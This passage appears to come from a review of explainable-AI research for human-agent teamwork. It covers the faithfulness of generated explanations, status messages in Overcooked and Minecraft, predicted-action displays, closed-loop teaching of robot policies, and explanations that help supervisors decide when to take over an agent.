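The surrogate trees in the 2025 study matched the rescue agents between 83% and 100% of the time, but they matched the agents less often in the other two games, 78% of the time in Pac-Man and 75% in a simple navigation task. At 78%, a tree has less than a 1% chance of matching the agent on all of 20 independent decisions. To avoid false explanations, the system explains an action only when the tree and the agent both choose it. This is a sensible precaution, but the two can choose the same action for different reasons. Readers also see only the cases where the two agreed, so they can't tell how often the tree was wrong.

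The language model then makes the remaining explanations sound equally certain. A sentence such as "the engineer is looking for rubble" reads the same whether the decision tree behind it matches the agent's actions every time or three times in four, and the reader no longer sees the numbers that might have prompted caution. Where there is little evidence, the model describes whatever is usual in such a game. The result is often plausible, so people have trouble spotting the errors.

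Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, tested whether well-written explanations of trained agents were also correct. They trained three policies for the survival game Crafter, using different rewards so that one sought diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. Language models then answered questions about the agents' behaviour in 41 scenarios. To score an answer, another model turned it into five predictions, each about what the agent would do if some detail of the situation were different. The researchers changed that detail in the game and ran the policy to check the prediction.

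Explanations from a language model without special tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions drawn from them came true. A version that used explanation tools and reflected on its own draft did little better, at 18%. The best existing method, a dashboard of charts and numbers, reached 20%, with a fluency score of 0.26.

Kim and colleagues raised the figure to 46% by testing the draft against the agent. Their system splits the draft into separate claims and looks for a change to the situation that would disprove each one. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a pickaxe to get iron, the system removes the iron and runs the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system drops the claim. Fluency hardly changed, at 0.97. More than half of the predictions still failed, so the explanations improved but remained unreliable.

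The same check would be easy to run in a simulated kitchen. Suppose a developer is told that the frozen cook is waiting for the soup. The developer can put a finished soup in the pot, leave everything else unchanged and run the policy. If the cook still doesn't move, the explanation is wrong.

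## Explaining while the task is under way

A developer can pause the game, put a soup in the pot and run the policy again, but the person cooking beside the agent has to take in any explanation while cooking, and must look away from the pots to read each message. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) criticised earlier research for looking for the right explanation while ignoring the mental effort of understanding it.

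In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) describe three choices a designer makes about an agent's messages. A message can cover the agent's current state, its reasons or its plans, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness. It can concern the immediate action, the next few steps or the overall goal, and it can reach the person through sight, sound or touch. They recommend fuller messages during planning and for unfamiliar tasks, and short cues in fast phases and for people who know the task well. They draw this advice from earlier literature rather than from an experiment of their own.

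Researchers have tested three kinds of content during joint tasks:

| Content | Example in a kitchen | What the person still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Status explanation, a short phrase saying what the agent is doing now | "Getting a dish" | Why, and what comes next |
| Rules | A decision tree with the active branch highlighted | Which branch will apply in a moment |
| Predicted actions | Three arrows leading from the agent towards a pot | What the agent will do at the pot |

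### What people learn from a phrase or a tree

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) compared status phrases with decision trees in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them. A person and a robot had to put up a four-level house from 89 pieces. The robot chopped wood, mined stone, crafted tools and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person's screen also showed the game from the robot's point of view.

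Two small trees, each with four leaves, controlled the robot. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to pick the robot's next job. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and, in a pilot study with 30 people, adjusted them to make the robot cooperative. The explanations were therefore certain to match the policy, which is rarely the case for a trained agent.

The status display showed only the trees' results, such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the robot's job and "Human is Building" for its inference about the person. The tree display also showed all the conditions and highlighted the active branches.

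In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and ten minutes with neither. Every two minutes the game stopped for multiple-choice questions on the three levels of situation awareness:

- Perception questions asked, for example, how much wood was in the chest. The displays made no significant difference, probably because people could already see both players' views.
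- Comprehension questions asked, for example, whether the robot took the wood in the chest into account. Both displays improved the answers, and trees improved them more than phrases did.
- Projection questions asked, for example, what the robot would do after its current job. Only trees gave a significant improvement over no explanation.

A phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood" doesn't indicate when the chopping will stop, whereas a tree shows the conditions for the next job. But some of the test questions were about conditions shown in the tree, such as what had to be true before the robot would mine cobblestone, so the test partly measured whether people could read and remember a diagram. Participants also had no task other than watching.

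### The same displays during the work

In the second experiment, 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, built the house themselves. Each built it once alone and then three times with the robot, getting phrases, trees and no explanation in random order. The researchers told them they would meet three different robots, but the policy was the same every time. Half the participants saw explanations of both the robot's inference about them and its choice of job, and the other half saw explanations of only its choice of job.

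The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 13 slower "novices" and 17 faster "experts". The novices finished significantly faster with status phrases than with trees or no explanation, and they were not significantly faster with trees than with no explanation. The experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when they saw both parts of the policy than when they saw only the choice of job.

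Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a cooperative robot, so reading about it took more attention than it saved. This fits the finding that a fuller display slowed them more. Novices could apparently use a phrase while building because it was shorter than a tree.

The researchers chose this split after they had seen the data, so the comparison needs to be repeated with groups defined in advance. They based the split on the solo times, not on the results with the robot, which makes it less arbitrary. "Novice" is also relative here. Someone who had never played might need an explanation more, but would have even less attention to spare for it.

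The two experiments can't show whether better awareness leads to faster building, because different people took part in each. The researchers did not test awareness in the second, because the questions would have interrupted the work. The novices may have understood the trees and gained nothing from them, or may never have read them.

Although the trees made neither group faster, people rated the robot with trees as more intelligent, a closer partner and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. Their workload ratings did not differ. A designer who asked these participants which display they preferred would probably have chosen trees.

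### Turning a trained agent's choices into phrases

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested status explanations from a trained agent in Overcooked-AI. The agent uses the HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agents) design, which Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*. It has two parts: a Manager that chooses among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, putting it in a pot or serving a soup, and a Worker that chooses the individual moves.

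The subtasks already have names, so a program can turn the Manager's choice directly into a phrase. This avoids the errors that a surrogate tree or a language model can introduce. When it appears, the phrase correctly describes the choice guiding the agent.

The Manager makes a new choice at every time step, however, which in this study meant ten times a second. In a trial with eight graduate students, a running display of these choices was too fast to follow, and many of the changes had no bearing on teamwork. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore sent a message only when one of four triggers applied, in this order of priority:

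1. **Blocking:** the person is on the agent's target square or one square from its path. The message might be "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup."
2. **Critical path:** the agent chooses a subtask that the team's progress depends on, such as adding the last onion. The message begins "I'll".
3. **Distance:** the agent has walked a set number of squares since its last message. The message begins "I'm going to".
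4. **Change of subtask:** the Manager switches to a different subtask. The message begins "Now I'll".

The program waited at least six seconds between messages, so an 80-second game could include about 13. One group of participants read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, where each one stayed for four seconds. Another group heard the same messages in the web browser's synthetic voice.

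The agent differed somewhat from the one that had done well in earlier tests. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trained their agents with imitations of people or with varied populations of partners, and people teamed with HA² agents outscored people teamed with comparable agents by over 18%. Fernandes and Sardinha kept the original Worker but trained a new Manager by self-play, which tends to produce rigid partners. During training, the new Manager also received its partner's current subtask as an input, which a person doesn't supply in that form. Their agent may therefore have been harder to work with than the published results for HA² suggest, with or without messages.

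### Four games with the agent

The study's 38 participants each played four games in Counter Circuit, a kitchen with a long central counter that cooks can walk around or pass things across. Most participants were experienced gamers.

| Group | People | Average score | Improvement per game | Rated bond with the agent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 14 | 125 | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 113 | 8.00 | 4.26 |
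| Speech | 10 | 116 | 11.20 | 3.23 |

Together, the two groups with messages averaged 114 points, compared with 125 without messages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). They also improved faster, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). With so few people, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent even if they don't raise the score at first. The speech group did improve more than twice as fast as the group without messages, but a group can also improve faster because it starts lower.

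The reported figures allow a rough check. If a group's average over four games is $m$ and its improvement per game is $b$, a straight line through its scores runs from $m - 1.5b$ in the first game to $m + 1.5b$ in the last:

| Group | Estimated first game | Estimated last game |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 118 | 132 |
| Text | 101 | 125 |
| Speech | 99 | 133 |

On this estimate, the speech group started about one soup behind the group without messages and ended level with it. People may have learned from the messages how the agent worked, or they may have found the messages distracting until they got used to them. The groups may also have differed by chance from the beginning. The slopes alone don't show which of these happened.

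A scored game before any messages would have shown whether the groups started equal. A final game with the messages turned off would have shown whether people had learned something they could still use. More games would also help, because faster learning matters much more if the speech group later overtakes the others than if everyone eventually reaches the same score.

### When "I'll get the soup" stops being true

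The clearest result was that people who heard the agent speak felt less of a partnership with it. Their average rating of 3.23 was significantly lower than the ratings for text and silence, which did not differ significantly from each other. The overall difference among the three conditions remained significant after a correction for testing 13 scales.

Fernandes and Sardinha trace this to how the agent makes decisions. A person who hears "I'll get the soup" takes it as a commitment and goes to do something else. But the statement describes only the agent's current choice. The Manager chooses again a tenth of a second later, so the plan may change before the agent reaches the pot.

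Suppose, for illustration, that the Manager repeats its previous choice 98% of the time and that the walk to the pot takes three seconds, or 30 steps. If the choices are independent, the probability that it never changes its choice on the way is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

The agent would then turn away from its announced subtask at least once on nearly half of these walks, even though every announcement was accurate when it was made. The study does not report how often this actually happened.

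The six-second pause makes the problem worse because it also delays corrections. If the Manager abandons the soup one second after announcing it, the person may not hear about the change for another five seconds.

Participants' comments fit this explanation. One person in the text group noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another, and began to watch its movements instead. Someone in the speech group had expected to get more in sync with the agent but felt increasingly blocked by it. A participant who got no messages wrote, "I think we became friends." The agent used the same policy in all three groups, but this participant had no announcements to compare with its behaviour.

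The Minecraft robot, in contrast, finished each job before choosing another, so a status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood" stayed true until the wood was chopped. These phrases made people feel closer to the robot. This fits the explanation, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

The voice itself could also have lowered the ratings. It varied with each participant's browser and operating system, and some people may have heard an unpleasant one. The speech group had only ten members. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until the later games, so their ratings are weak evidence of how people react to unreliable written announcements.

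An experiment could separate these causes by giving two groups agents with the same voice, one that keeps to its announced subtasks and one that doesn't. If the ratings recover only with the first agent, the broken announcements are the cause. Until someone runs this experiment, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Making the agent keep to its subtasks could also have drawbacks. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the Manager choose at every step because this improved both learning and performance with the computing time they had. An agent that never reconsidered would also keep walking towards a soup that its partner had already taken. A designer could instead delay each announcement until the agent has kept the same choice for half a second, or let corrections such as "Leaving the soup to you" skip the six-second pause. The wording could also help, since "heading for the soup" is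 less of a commitment than "I'll get the soup".

### Drawing the next three actions

Many trained agents have no named subtasks to announce. For such agents, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate neural network that predicts the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game, leaving the agent's own policy unchanged. They describe it in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*. The network learned from recordings of the agent playing with itself and with partners of different skill. During a game in Overcooked-AI, the screen shows the network's predictions as arrows and icons in front of the agent.

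They divided 87 people into three groups: one saw these predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Everyone played in five kitchens, once with a self-play agent and once with a fictitious co-play agent. With both agents, the real predictions significantly raised team scores in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions did not help, so the benefit came from the information, not from having arrows on the screen.

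Such a display may be unnecessary when the cooks' routes hardly cross, as in the fifth kitchen, Clear Division. Most teams there had one cook bring ingredients while the other served the soup, so people had little reason to care which way the agent would turn.

The statistical tests treat games by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study also measured awareness by asking people how well they could predict the agent, whereas Paleja and colleagues tested participants with questions. Still, the gain appeared in several kitchens and with two trained agents, and the random arrows are a good control. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of a gain in team performance than either study of status phrases.

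The arrows show only the agent's next three actions, which cover 0.6 seconds because the game ran at five steps a second. That is long enough to show which side of a counter the agent will take, but too short to show who should fetch the next dish.

The network's predictions were also often wrong. When the agents worked with people, it correctly predicted between 77% and 87% of the fictitious co-play agent's actions, depending on the kitchen, and between 60% and 82% of the self-play agent's. It was less accurate with people than with simulated partners in seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, probably because people put the agents in situations that were missing from the network's training data.

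People seem to have tolerated these errors better than the broken announcements in the speech study. One likely reason is that the screen soon replaces a wrong arrow, while a person may plan the next several seconds around a wrong sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest predicting the agent's current goal instead of its individual actions. This would give people more information but bring back the problem of goals that change before the agent reaches them.

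### Fewer messages, at better moments

Even short messages can be too much for people working in a busy kitchen. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers with an agent that combined hand-written rules with a language model. Its messages were shorter than ten words. People did best when neither side could send messages. Their average best score was then 177 to 181, depending on the version of the agent, compared with 169 to 170 when only the agent could send messages and 164 to 165 when both could.

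Most people who received messages found them hard to attend to and watched the agent's actions instead, though some said the messages stopped them from repeating work the agent was already doing. Participants in the speech study had wanted a two-way conversation, but in the burger kitchen, most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game. To send one, they had to let go of the game controls and click a button with the mouse, so an easier method, such as speaking to the agent, might still work better.

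An agent can send fewer messages by explaining only what would surprise the person. A framework described in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) triggers an explanation when an action departs from the agent's past behaviour or from the plan. A cook that has always walked clockwise would say nothing while it kept doing so, but would warn its partner before first walking counterclockwise. None of the four triggers in the Overcooked-AI study depends on what the person already expects.

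*Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) compared two assistants that gave spoken alerts. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four drones and had to click on any that became critical. They had learned about some of the coming problems in a briefing. One assistant announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other, a planner, chose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail, based on what the listener knew.

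The planner builds on a model of how people interpret incomplete statements. If a listener hears an alert $u$, the probability they give to a meaning $p$ is

$$L(p \mid u) \propto S(u \mid p)\,P(p),$$

where $P(p)$ is what they believed beforehand and $S(u \mid p)$ is how likely a speaker would be to use those words for that meaning. In a simple version of the model, the speaker looks for the alert with the highest value of $\log L(p \mid u) - C(u)$, where $C(u)$ is the cost of saying it.

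Suppose "battery low" could refer to drone 1 or drone 3, and the problem is with drone 3. A briefed listener might already give drone 3 a probability of 0.9. Naming the drone raises this to 1, which increases the log probability by about 0.11, so the extra words are worthwhile only if the penalty for them is smaller than that. For a listener who considers the two drones equally likely, the increase is about 0.69, so the planner has much more reason to name the drone.

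People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. With the planner, they also detected more problems and detected them sooner, without reporting greater mental demand. The largest gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered fewer problems, although the model had predicted that well-briefed listeners would benefit most. The planner used the time saved by shortening alerts to tell people about problems they didn't know were coming.

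These alerts described events in the world rather than an agent's intentions, and the planner had exact information about what each briefing contained. It also selected which problems to mention, so the assistants differed in more than brevity. A kitchen agent would have to estimate what its partner knows, perhaps from the messages the partner has already heard and acted on.

Sound and light suit different kinds of content. In *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), 84 people practised emergency medical care in small teams with a supply cart controlled by a hidden operator. They found the cart more useful and easier to use when it spoke the location of supplies and flashed lights as a reminder to give medication than when it used lights for location and speech for reminders. In an earlier pilot, the phrase "Kindly open drawer 1" took so long that people started searching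 the drawers before it finished, so the researchers shortened it to "Drawer 1".

### Choosing what the agent should communicate

A developer can choose between spoken phrases and on-screen arrows by running the agent with a range of partners, including people, and counting how often it completes the subtasks it would have announced. If it nearly always completes them, a short spoken phrase gives the partner time to plan around the agent's next subtask. If it often abandons them, arrows redrawn at every step are safer, and the developer may want to change the agent before adding speech.

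Decision trees work better in a pause or a briefing, when people have time to read them. During the task, a message is most useful just before a choice that affects the partner, such as which way to walk round the ring or who will fetch the only dish. The agent should send corrections immediately, even if it has only just spoken.

Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but they can't easily ignore it, so it should be rare and reliable. Predictions about movement belong next to the agent, where the person is already looking. The text bar at the bottom of the screen was a poor place for messages because one participant didn't notice them until the last game.

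The amount of explanation should also change as the person gains experience. A newcomer might start with status phrases, then get fewer of them or turn them off. From the first game onwards, the developer should compare team scores with and without the messages rather than rely on whether people like them.

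## Teaching a policy and testing what the person has learned

People can like an explanation and still not understand the agent. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and hunted ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

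| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, but did barely better than guessing when they used it. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. The expected rewards got the lowest ratings but the second-best accuracy. Most of that advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants could identify because it was the only one with negative rewards.

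*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and test results, and people were satisfied even with explanations that had no useful content. One reason may be the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanation may therefore increase trust without increasing understanding.

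In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people who rated a system as more predictable predicted it somewhat better. But replacing bar charts with pictures that highlight the important inputs raised the ratings without improving the predictions. So ratings may help identify who understands a system, but they are a poor way to choose between explanations.

### Four tests for a kitchen

A stronger test makes people use what they have learned. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several such tests for agents. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had earlier measured whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, both as things stood and under changed conditions. For a cooking task, the questions might be:

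| What the person has to do | Example question |
|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The pot holds two onions, and the agent is beside the onion supply with empty hands. What will it do next? |
| Predict the action under changed conditions | Everything is the same, but you are now standing between the agent and the pot. What will it do? |
| Say what would make the agent act differently | The agent is carrying an onion to the left pot. What would have to change for it to use the right pot? |
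| Choose a complementary action | The agent is about to add the third onion. What should you do now? |

Predicting the next action is the easiest test to run, because the developer only has to check what the policy does. It is also the easiest to pass without learning anything, since common sense is enough wherever any cook would do the same thing as the agent. A status phrase that announces the next job would give the answer away. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, which shows how well people do with common sense alone. Changing the conditions also helps, because people can't repeat an example they remember.

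A person can say what would make the agent act differently only if they know which facts its choice depends on. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers moved, removed or blocked objects and asked people what was causing the agent's problem. People who got explanations identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants had to find the event that switched a simulated car from normal driving to a different policy. One such event was being in the second lane above another car. A kitchen version of this test could have participants find what makes the frozen cook freeze.

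Asking the person to choose an action that complements the agent's comes closest to testing what a partner has to do, but the best action can't be read from the agent's policy alone. A developer could find it by pausing the game, trying each of the person's options and letting the agent play on with a simulated partner. If fetching a dish leads to 60 points on average and fetching a fourth onion leads to 40, the dish is the better choice.

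For real teams, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score and counting conflicts, such as two partners blocking each other or starting the same job. The goal is a high score, but a team can also get one without any explanation, for example because the agent does all the adapting.

### A teacher that keeps track of the learner

Tests can also guide the teaching. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a program that teaches people how a robot makes trade-offs. The delivery robot loses 1 point for every step and 3 for going through mud. The learner knows that steps and mud matter, but must work out how much each matters from the robot's routes.

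The program keeps a set of guesses about what the learner believes. Each guess, called a particle, is one possible set of costs, and its weight is the probability that the learner holds that belief. The whole set is a particle filter. When the learner sees a demonstration or answers a test, the program updates every weight:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},$$

where $p_i$ measures how well belief $i$ fits what the learner has just seen or answered.

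Suppose there are only four possible beliefs, all equally likely at first: the penalty for mud equals that of 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps. For simplicity, let $p_i$ be 0.7 for a belief that fits and 0.3 for one that doesn't. These values are realistic for a novice. *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) estimated from human data that novices put about 70% of their belief on the side that a demonstration supports, and proficient learners about 81%.

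In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a muddy square, so the penalty for crossing mud must be at least two steps. In the second, a detour would take four extra steps and the robot goes through the mud, so the penalty can be at most four. The learner then takes a test in which the detour adds two steps, and wrongly sends the robot through the mud. That answer is consistent only with believing that the penalty is zero or one.

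| Believed cost of mud | Start | After demonstration 1 | After demonstration 2 | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 1 step | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 3 steps (true) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 5 steps | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The first update gives the true belief a probability of $0.25 \times 0.7 / (0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.35$. After two demonstrations, the program gives it the highest probability of any belief. The wrong answer removes that lead, which is a good reason for the program to go back to the penalty for mud before moving on.

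The real program handles three features at once, and a belief loses more weight the worse it fits an answer. If an answer contradicts nearly all the particles, the program resets them.

To choose a demonstration, the program takes a varied sample of likely beliefs and predicts the route that a person with each belief would expect. It then looks for a situation where the robot's real route differs from those expectations but teaches only one new thing. For example, after seeing the robot avoid mud, a person may wrongly expect it to make long detours as well, so the second demonstration corrects that expectation.

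*Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) measures a test's difficulty by the share of the learner's likely beliefs that would lead to the right answer. In the example, that share was 0.63, so the program would have predicted that the learner was more likely than not to answer correctly.

After a mistake, the program shows the learner the correct route, gives a simple demonstration of the same point and sets another test. If the learner fails again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they succeed, then starts the next lesson.

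### What closed-loop teaching achieved

Lee and colleagues tested the method online with three groups of 68 people. The first group saw demonstrations chosen in advance. The second also took tests and saw the correct answers. The third got the full loop, which added demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, so more teaching doesn't explain the full loop's advantage.

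Every participant learned about the delivery robot and a second robot that could fetch a skateboard to lose less reward per step. The researchers showed objects as abstract shapes so that participants couldn't assume that mud was bad. Participants then predicted each robot's route in six new layouts. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by taking the participant's route instead of the best one.

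Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full loop. The full loop's 43% reduction from demonstrations alone was significant and came mainly from the harder skateboard task. The group with tests and corrections did not differ significantly from either of the others, but its average was close to the full loop's, so ordinary tests with feedback may provide much of the benefit. No group got extra help chosen without a particle filter, so the study can't show that modelling the learner's beliefs helped.

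Self-rated understanding was about the same in all three groups, so self-ratings alone would not have shown the improvement. In the skateboard task, people who took tests without getting extra help found the teaching less usable than people who saw only demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suspect that people get frustrated when they discover a gap in their understanding and get no further instruction.

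Other results suggest that the approach could extend beyond a fixed lesson for one person. Qian and Unhelkar (2022) found that interactive teaching helped people form an accurate mental model of an agent faster. In a simulation by Jayaraman and colleagues, three learners needed about 8 rounds of teaching as a group, compared with 17 when the program taught them one at a time. Those learners were also particle filters, so the result needs testing with people, who might help or confuse one another.

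A larger problem for coordination is that the method teaches people what the robot is rewarded for, but they must still work out how it will behave. In the ring-shaped corridor, for example, a person who knows the reward still can't tell which way the agent will walk. Someone who knew that the frozen cook earned points for soup would wrongly expect it to start cooking.

People don't always reason from rewards. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people reconstruct policies in different ways in different contexts, and that examples can work better when the selection method matches how people are reasoning. A program for teaching coordination could apply the same update to beliefs about habits, such as "walks clockwise" and "walks counterclockwise", though nobody seems to have tested this.

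### Correcting a wrong route

In mathematics lessons, students who explain and correct wrong answers tend to do better on later tests than students who only solve problems. One likely reason is that they have to examine misconceptions they may share. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) applied this idea to the delivery and skateboard robots.

After some correct demonstrations, the learner sees a new layout with a route the robot would not take, such as a shortcut through mud. The learner writes down why the route is wrong, draws the right one and explains it. Narayan took the wrong routes from answers in the study by Lee and colleagues, usually choosing the most common mistake in each test.

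Twelve people learned this way, 13 explained their own predictions without seeing wrong routes, and 14 made predictions without explaining anything. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots' behavior, either straight after the lesson or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. They also reported similar mental effort.

Only 30 of the 39 participants took the second test. On average, both groups that had written explanations got more routes right than before, while the third group got fewer. Narayan presents this in the abstract as a sign of better retention, but with 8 to 12 people in each group, it could easily be chance. Even if the pattern is real, it may come from writing explanations rather than seeing errors, since regret fell most in the group that had only explained its own predictions.

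The written answers did somewhat support the particle filter's assumption about how people learn. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards. But these tasks were built around costs and rewards, and people might reason differently in a kitchen.

A lesson on a trained cook could include a wrong example, in which the agent sets off counterclockwise, and have the learner say what is wrong. An ordinary clip shows which direction the agent takes, but not that it never takes the other.

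### Deciding when to take over

A supervisor who can take control from an agent mainly needs to know where it fails. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, describe a setting where an agent works alone and a person can take over at any moment for a fixed number of steps. Each take-over has a cost $c$. Leaving later take-overs aside, it is worthwhile in situation $s$ if

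$$V_{\text{person}}(s) - V_{\text{agent}}(s) > c,$$

where $V_{\text{person}}(s)$ is the expected total reward if the person takes over now and hands control back afterwards, and $V_{\text{agent}}(s)$ is the expected total if the agent carries on. Suppose the person's total would be 55 points and a take-over costs 10. If the agent would earn 40, the person should step in. If it would earn 52, they should leave it alone, although they would do slightly better themselves.

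A summary designed to convey the agent's usual behaviour gives priority to common situations. Menkes and colleagues would instead show situations where it is uncertain how well different actions will turn out. They give the example of a self-driving car that occasionally changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. This situation is common, but the supervisor doesn't need to see it because the lane changes make no difference to safety or travel time.

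Three methods have been proposed for scoring a set of examples. One gives higher scores to sets that reduce uncertainty about the value of the agent's actions, another to sets from which a program can estimate those values accurately, and the third to sets from which a program can predict the agent's actions. A search program then combines high-scoring sets to find better ones.

Only the third score has been tested in the take-over experiment. The researchers built a car that drove well in three lanes but, in the leftmost lane, only accelerated or only slowed down. They showed 160 people five clips of the car, chosen to have either a high or a low score. Participants then saw pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring clips made significantly better choices (p = 0.02).

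However, the third score is inconsistent with the argument about the empty road, because it weights every recorded situation equally. Common situations therefore still dominate, whether or not they matter. None of the three scores compares the agent with the person or accounts for the downsides of taking over.

Participants didn't control a moving car either, so the experiment can't show whether people would step in at the right time or whether the team would do better. The fault was also artificial and easy to describe in a few words. In a pilot study, people who saw a collision in the clips associated the agent with collisions regardless of how it chose its speed and lanes, so a single dramatic clip may distract supervisors from the pattern they need to learn.

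The critical states of Huang and colleagues suggest a simpler rule for taking over. The person should step in when a situation looks critical to them but resembles nothing on the agent's own list of critical states. In the Pong study, though, almost half of the participants said they would take over in a critical situation even after seeing the agent handle a similar one correctly. People who saw the critical states of the two trained drivers were less inclined to take over in general. These decisions were also hypothetical.

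All of these methods choose examples from situations the agent has already met, so they could easily miss a failure like the frozen cook's.

### When the learner is also the partner

The Ms. Pac-Man agents, the delivery and skateboard robots, the Pong player and the cars all acted alone, so closed-loop teaching, erroneous examples and the take-over proposal have been tested only on single agents. Nothing the learners did changed what those agents did next. The robots in the studies by Lee and colleagues and by Narayan always took the best route for a known reward, which a trained agent may not do. In the Minecraft and robot-team studies, people answered questions about joint tasks, but only as onlookers.

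In a joint task, nobody can predict the agent's next few moves without knowing what the person will do. A person who has two options at each of five points can make $2^5 = 32$ different sequences of choices, but will see the result of only one.

A person's own habits affect which of the agent's behaviors they see, so someone who always cooks alone may never see an adaptive agent share ingredients. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) includes this limit in its model of a person clearing a table with a robot. The person can learn only about the option that was played, not about all the options at once.

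The agent may also be learning about the person. In a table-carrying task described in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the robot first moves straight ahead to find out whether the person will follow or insist on going left, then adapts to what they do. A learner who took that first move as a fixed preference would predict the robot's first move correctly but get its later moves wrong.

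A test for someone who will partner with the agent therefore has to specify that person's move, and should include moves they wouldn't normally make. A teacher could ask what the agent will do if the person carries an onion to the pot, and what it will do if they leave the onion on the counter. The developer would have to run the agent in both cases to know the answers. With the frozen cook, the second run would have exposed the problem before anyone played with the agent.

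## Letting people edit the policy themselves

The player who worked out the frozen cook's habit could adapt to it but not change it. Paleja and colleagues built an editor that lets people change an agent's habits by rewriting its decision tree between games.

### Play, read, edit, play again

The person plays a round of 200 time steps with the agent and then opens its tree. At the start, the tree has only two or three leaves, depending on the kitchen. The person can add or remove tests, change which feature a test uses, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. The tree can grow to four tests deep, which allows up to 16 leaves. The person can take as long as they like. The program then displays the finished tree, and the agent follows it in the next round.

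People can judge the effect of adding a test to the policy more easily than the effect of changing a probability. Suppose an agent that passes items across a barrier fetches a dish 25% of the time and an onion otherwise, and its partner keeps running out of dishes. If a person raises the chance of a dish to 35%, the agent will bring 1.2 more dishes on average over 12 trips. But the number of dishes in 12 trips varies by about 1.5 either way by chance, so the agent may well bring fewer in the next round. If the person instead adds a test for whether a soup is ready, and has the agent fetch a dish when one is, they can see straight away whether the rule works.

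People can use only the features and actions that the designers provided. For example, no edit can make the agent go round the ring-shaped corridor the other way, because the route planner sets its direction.

### A rule that needs another rule

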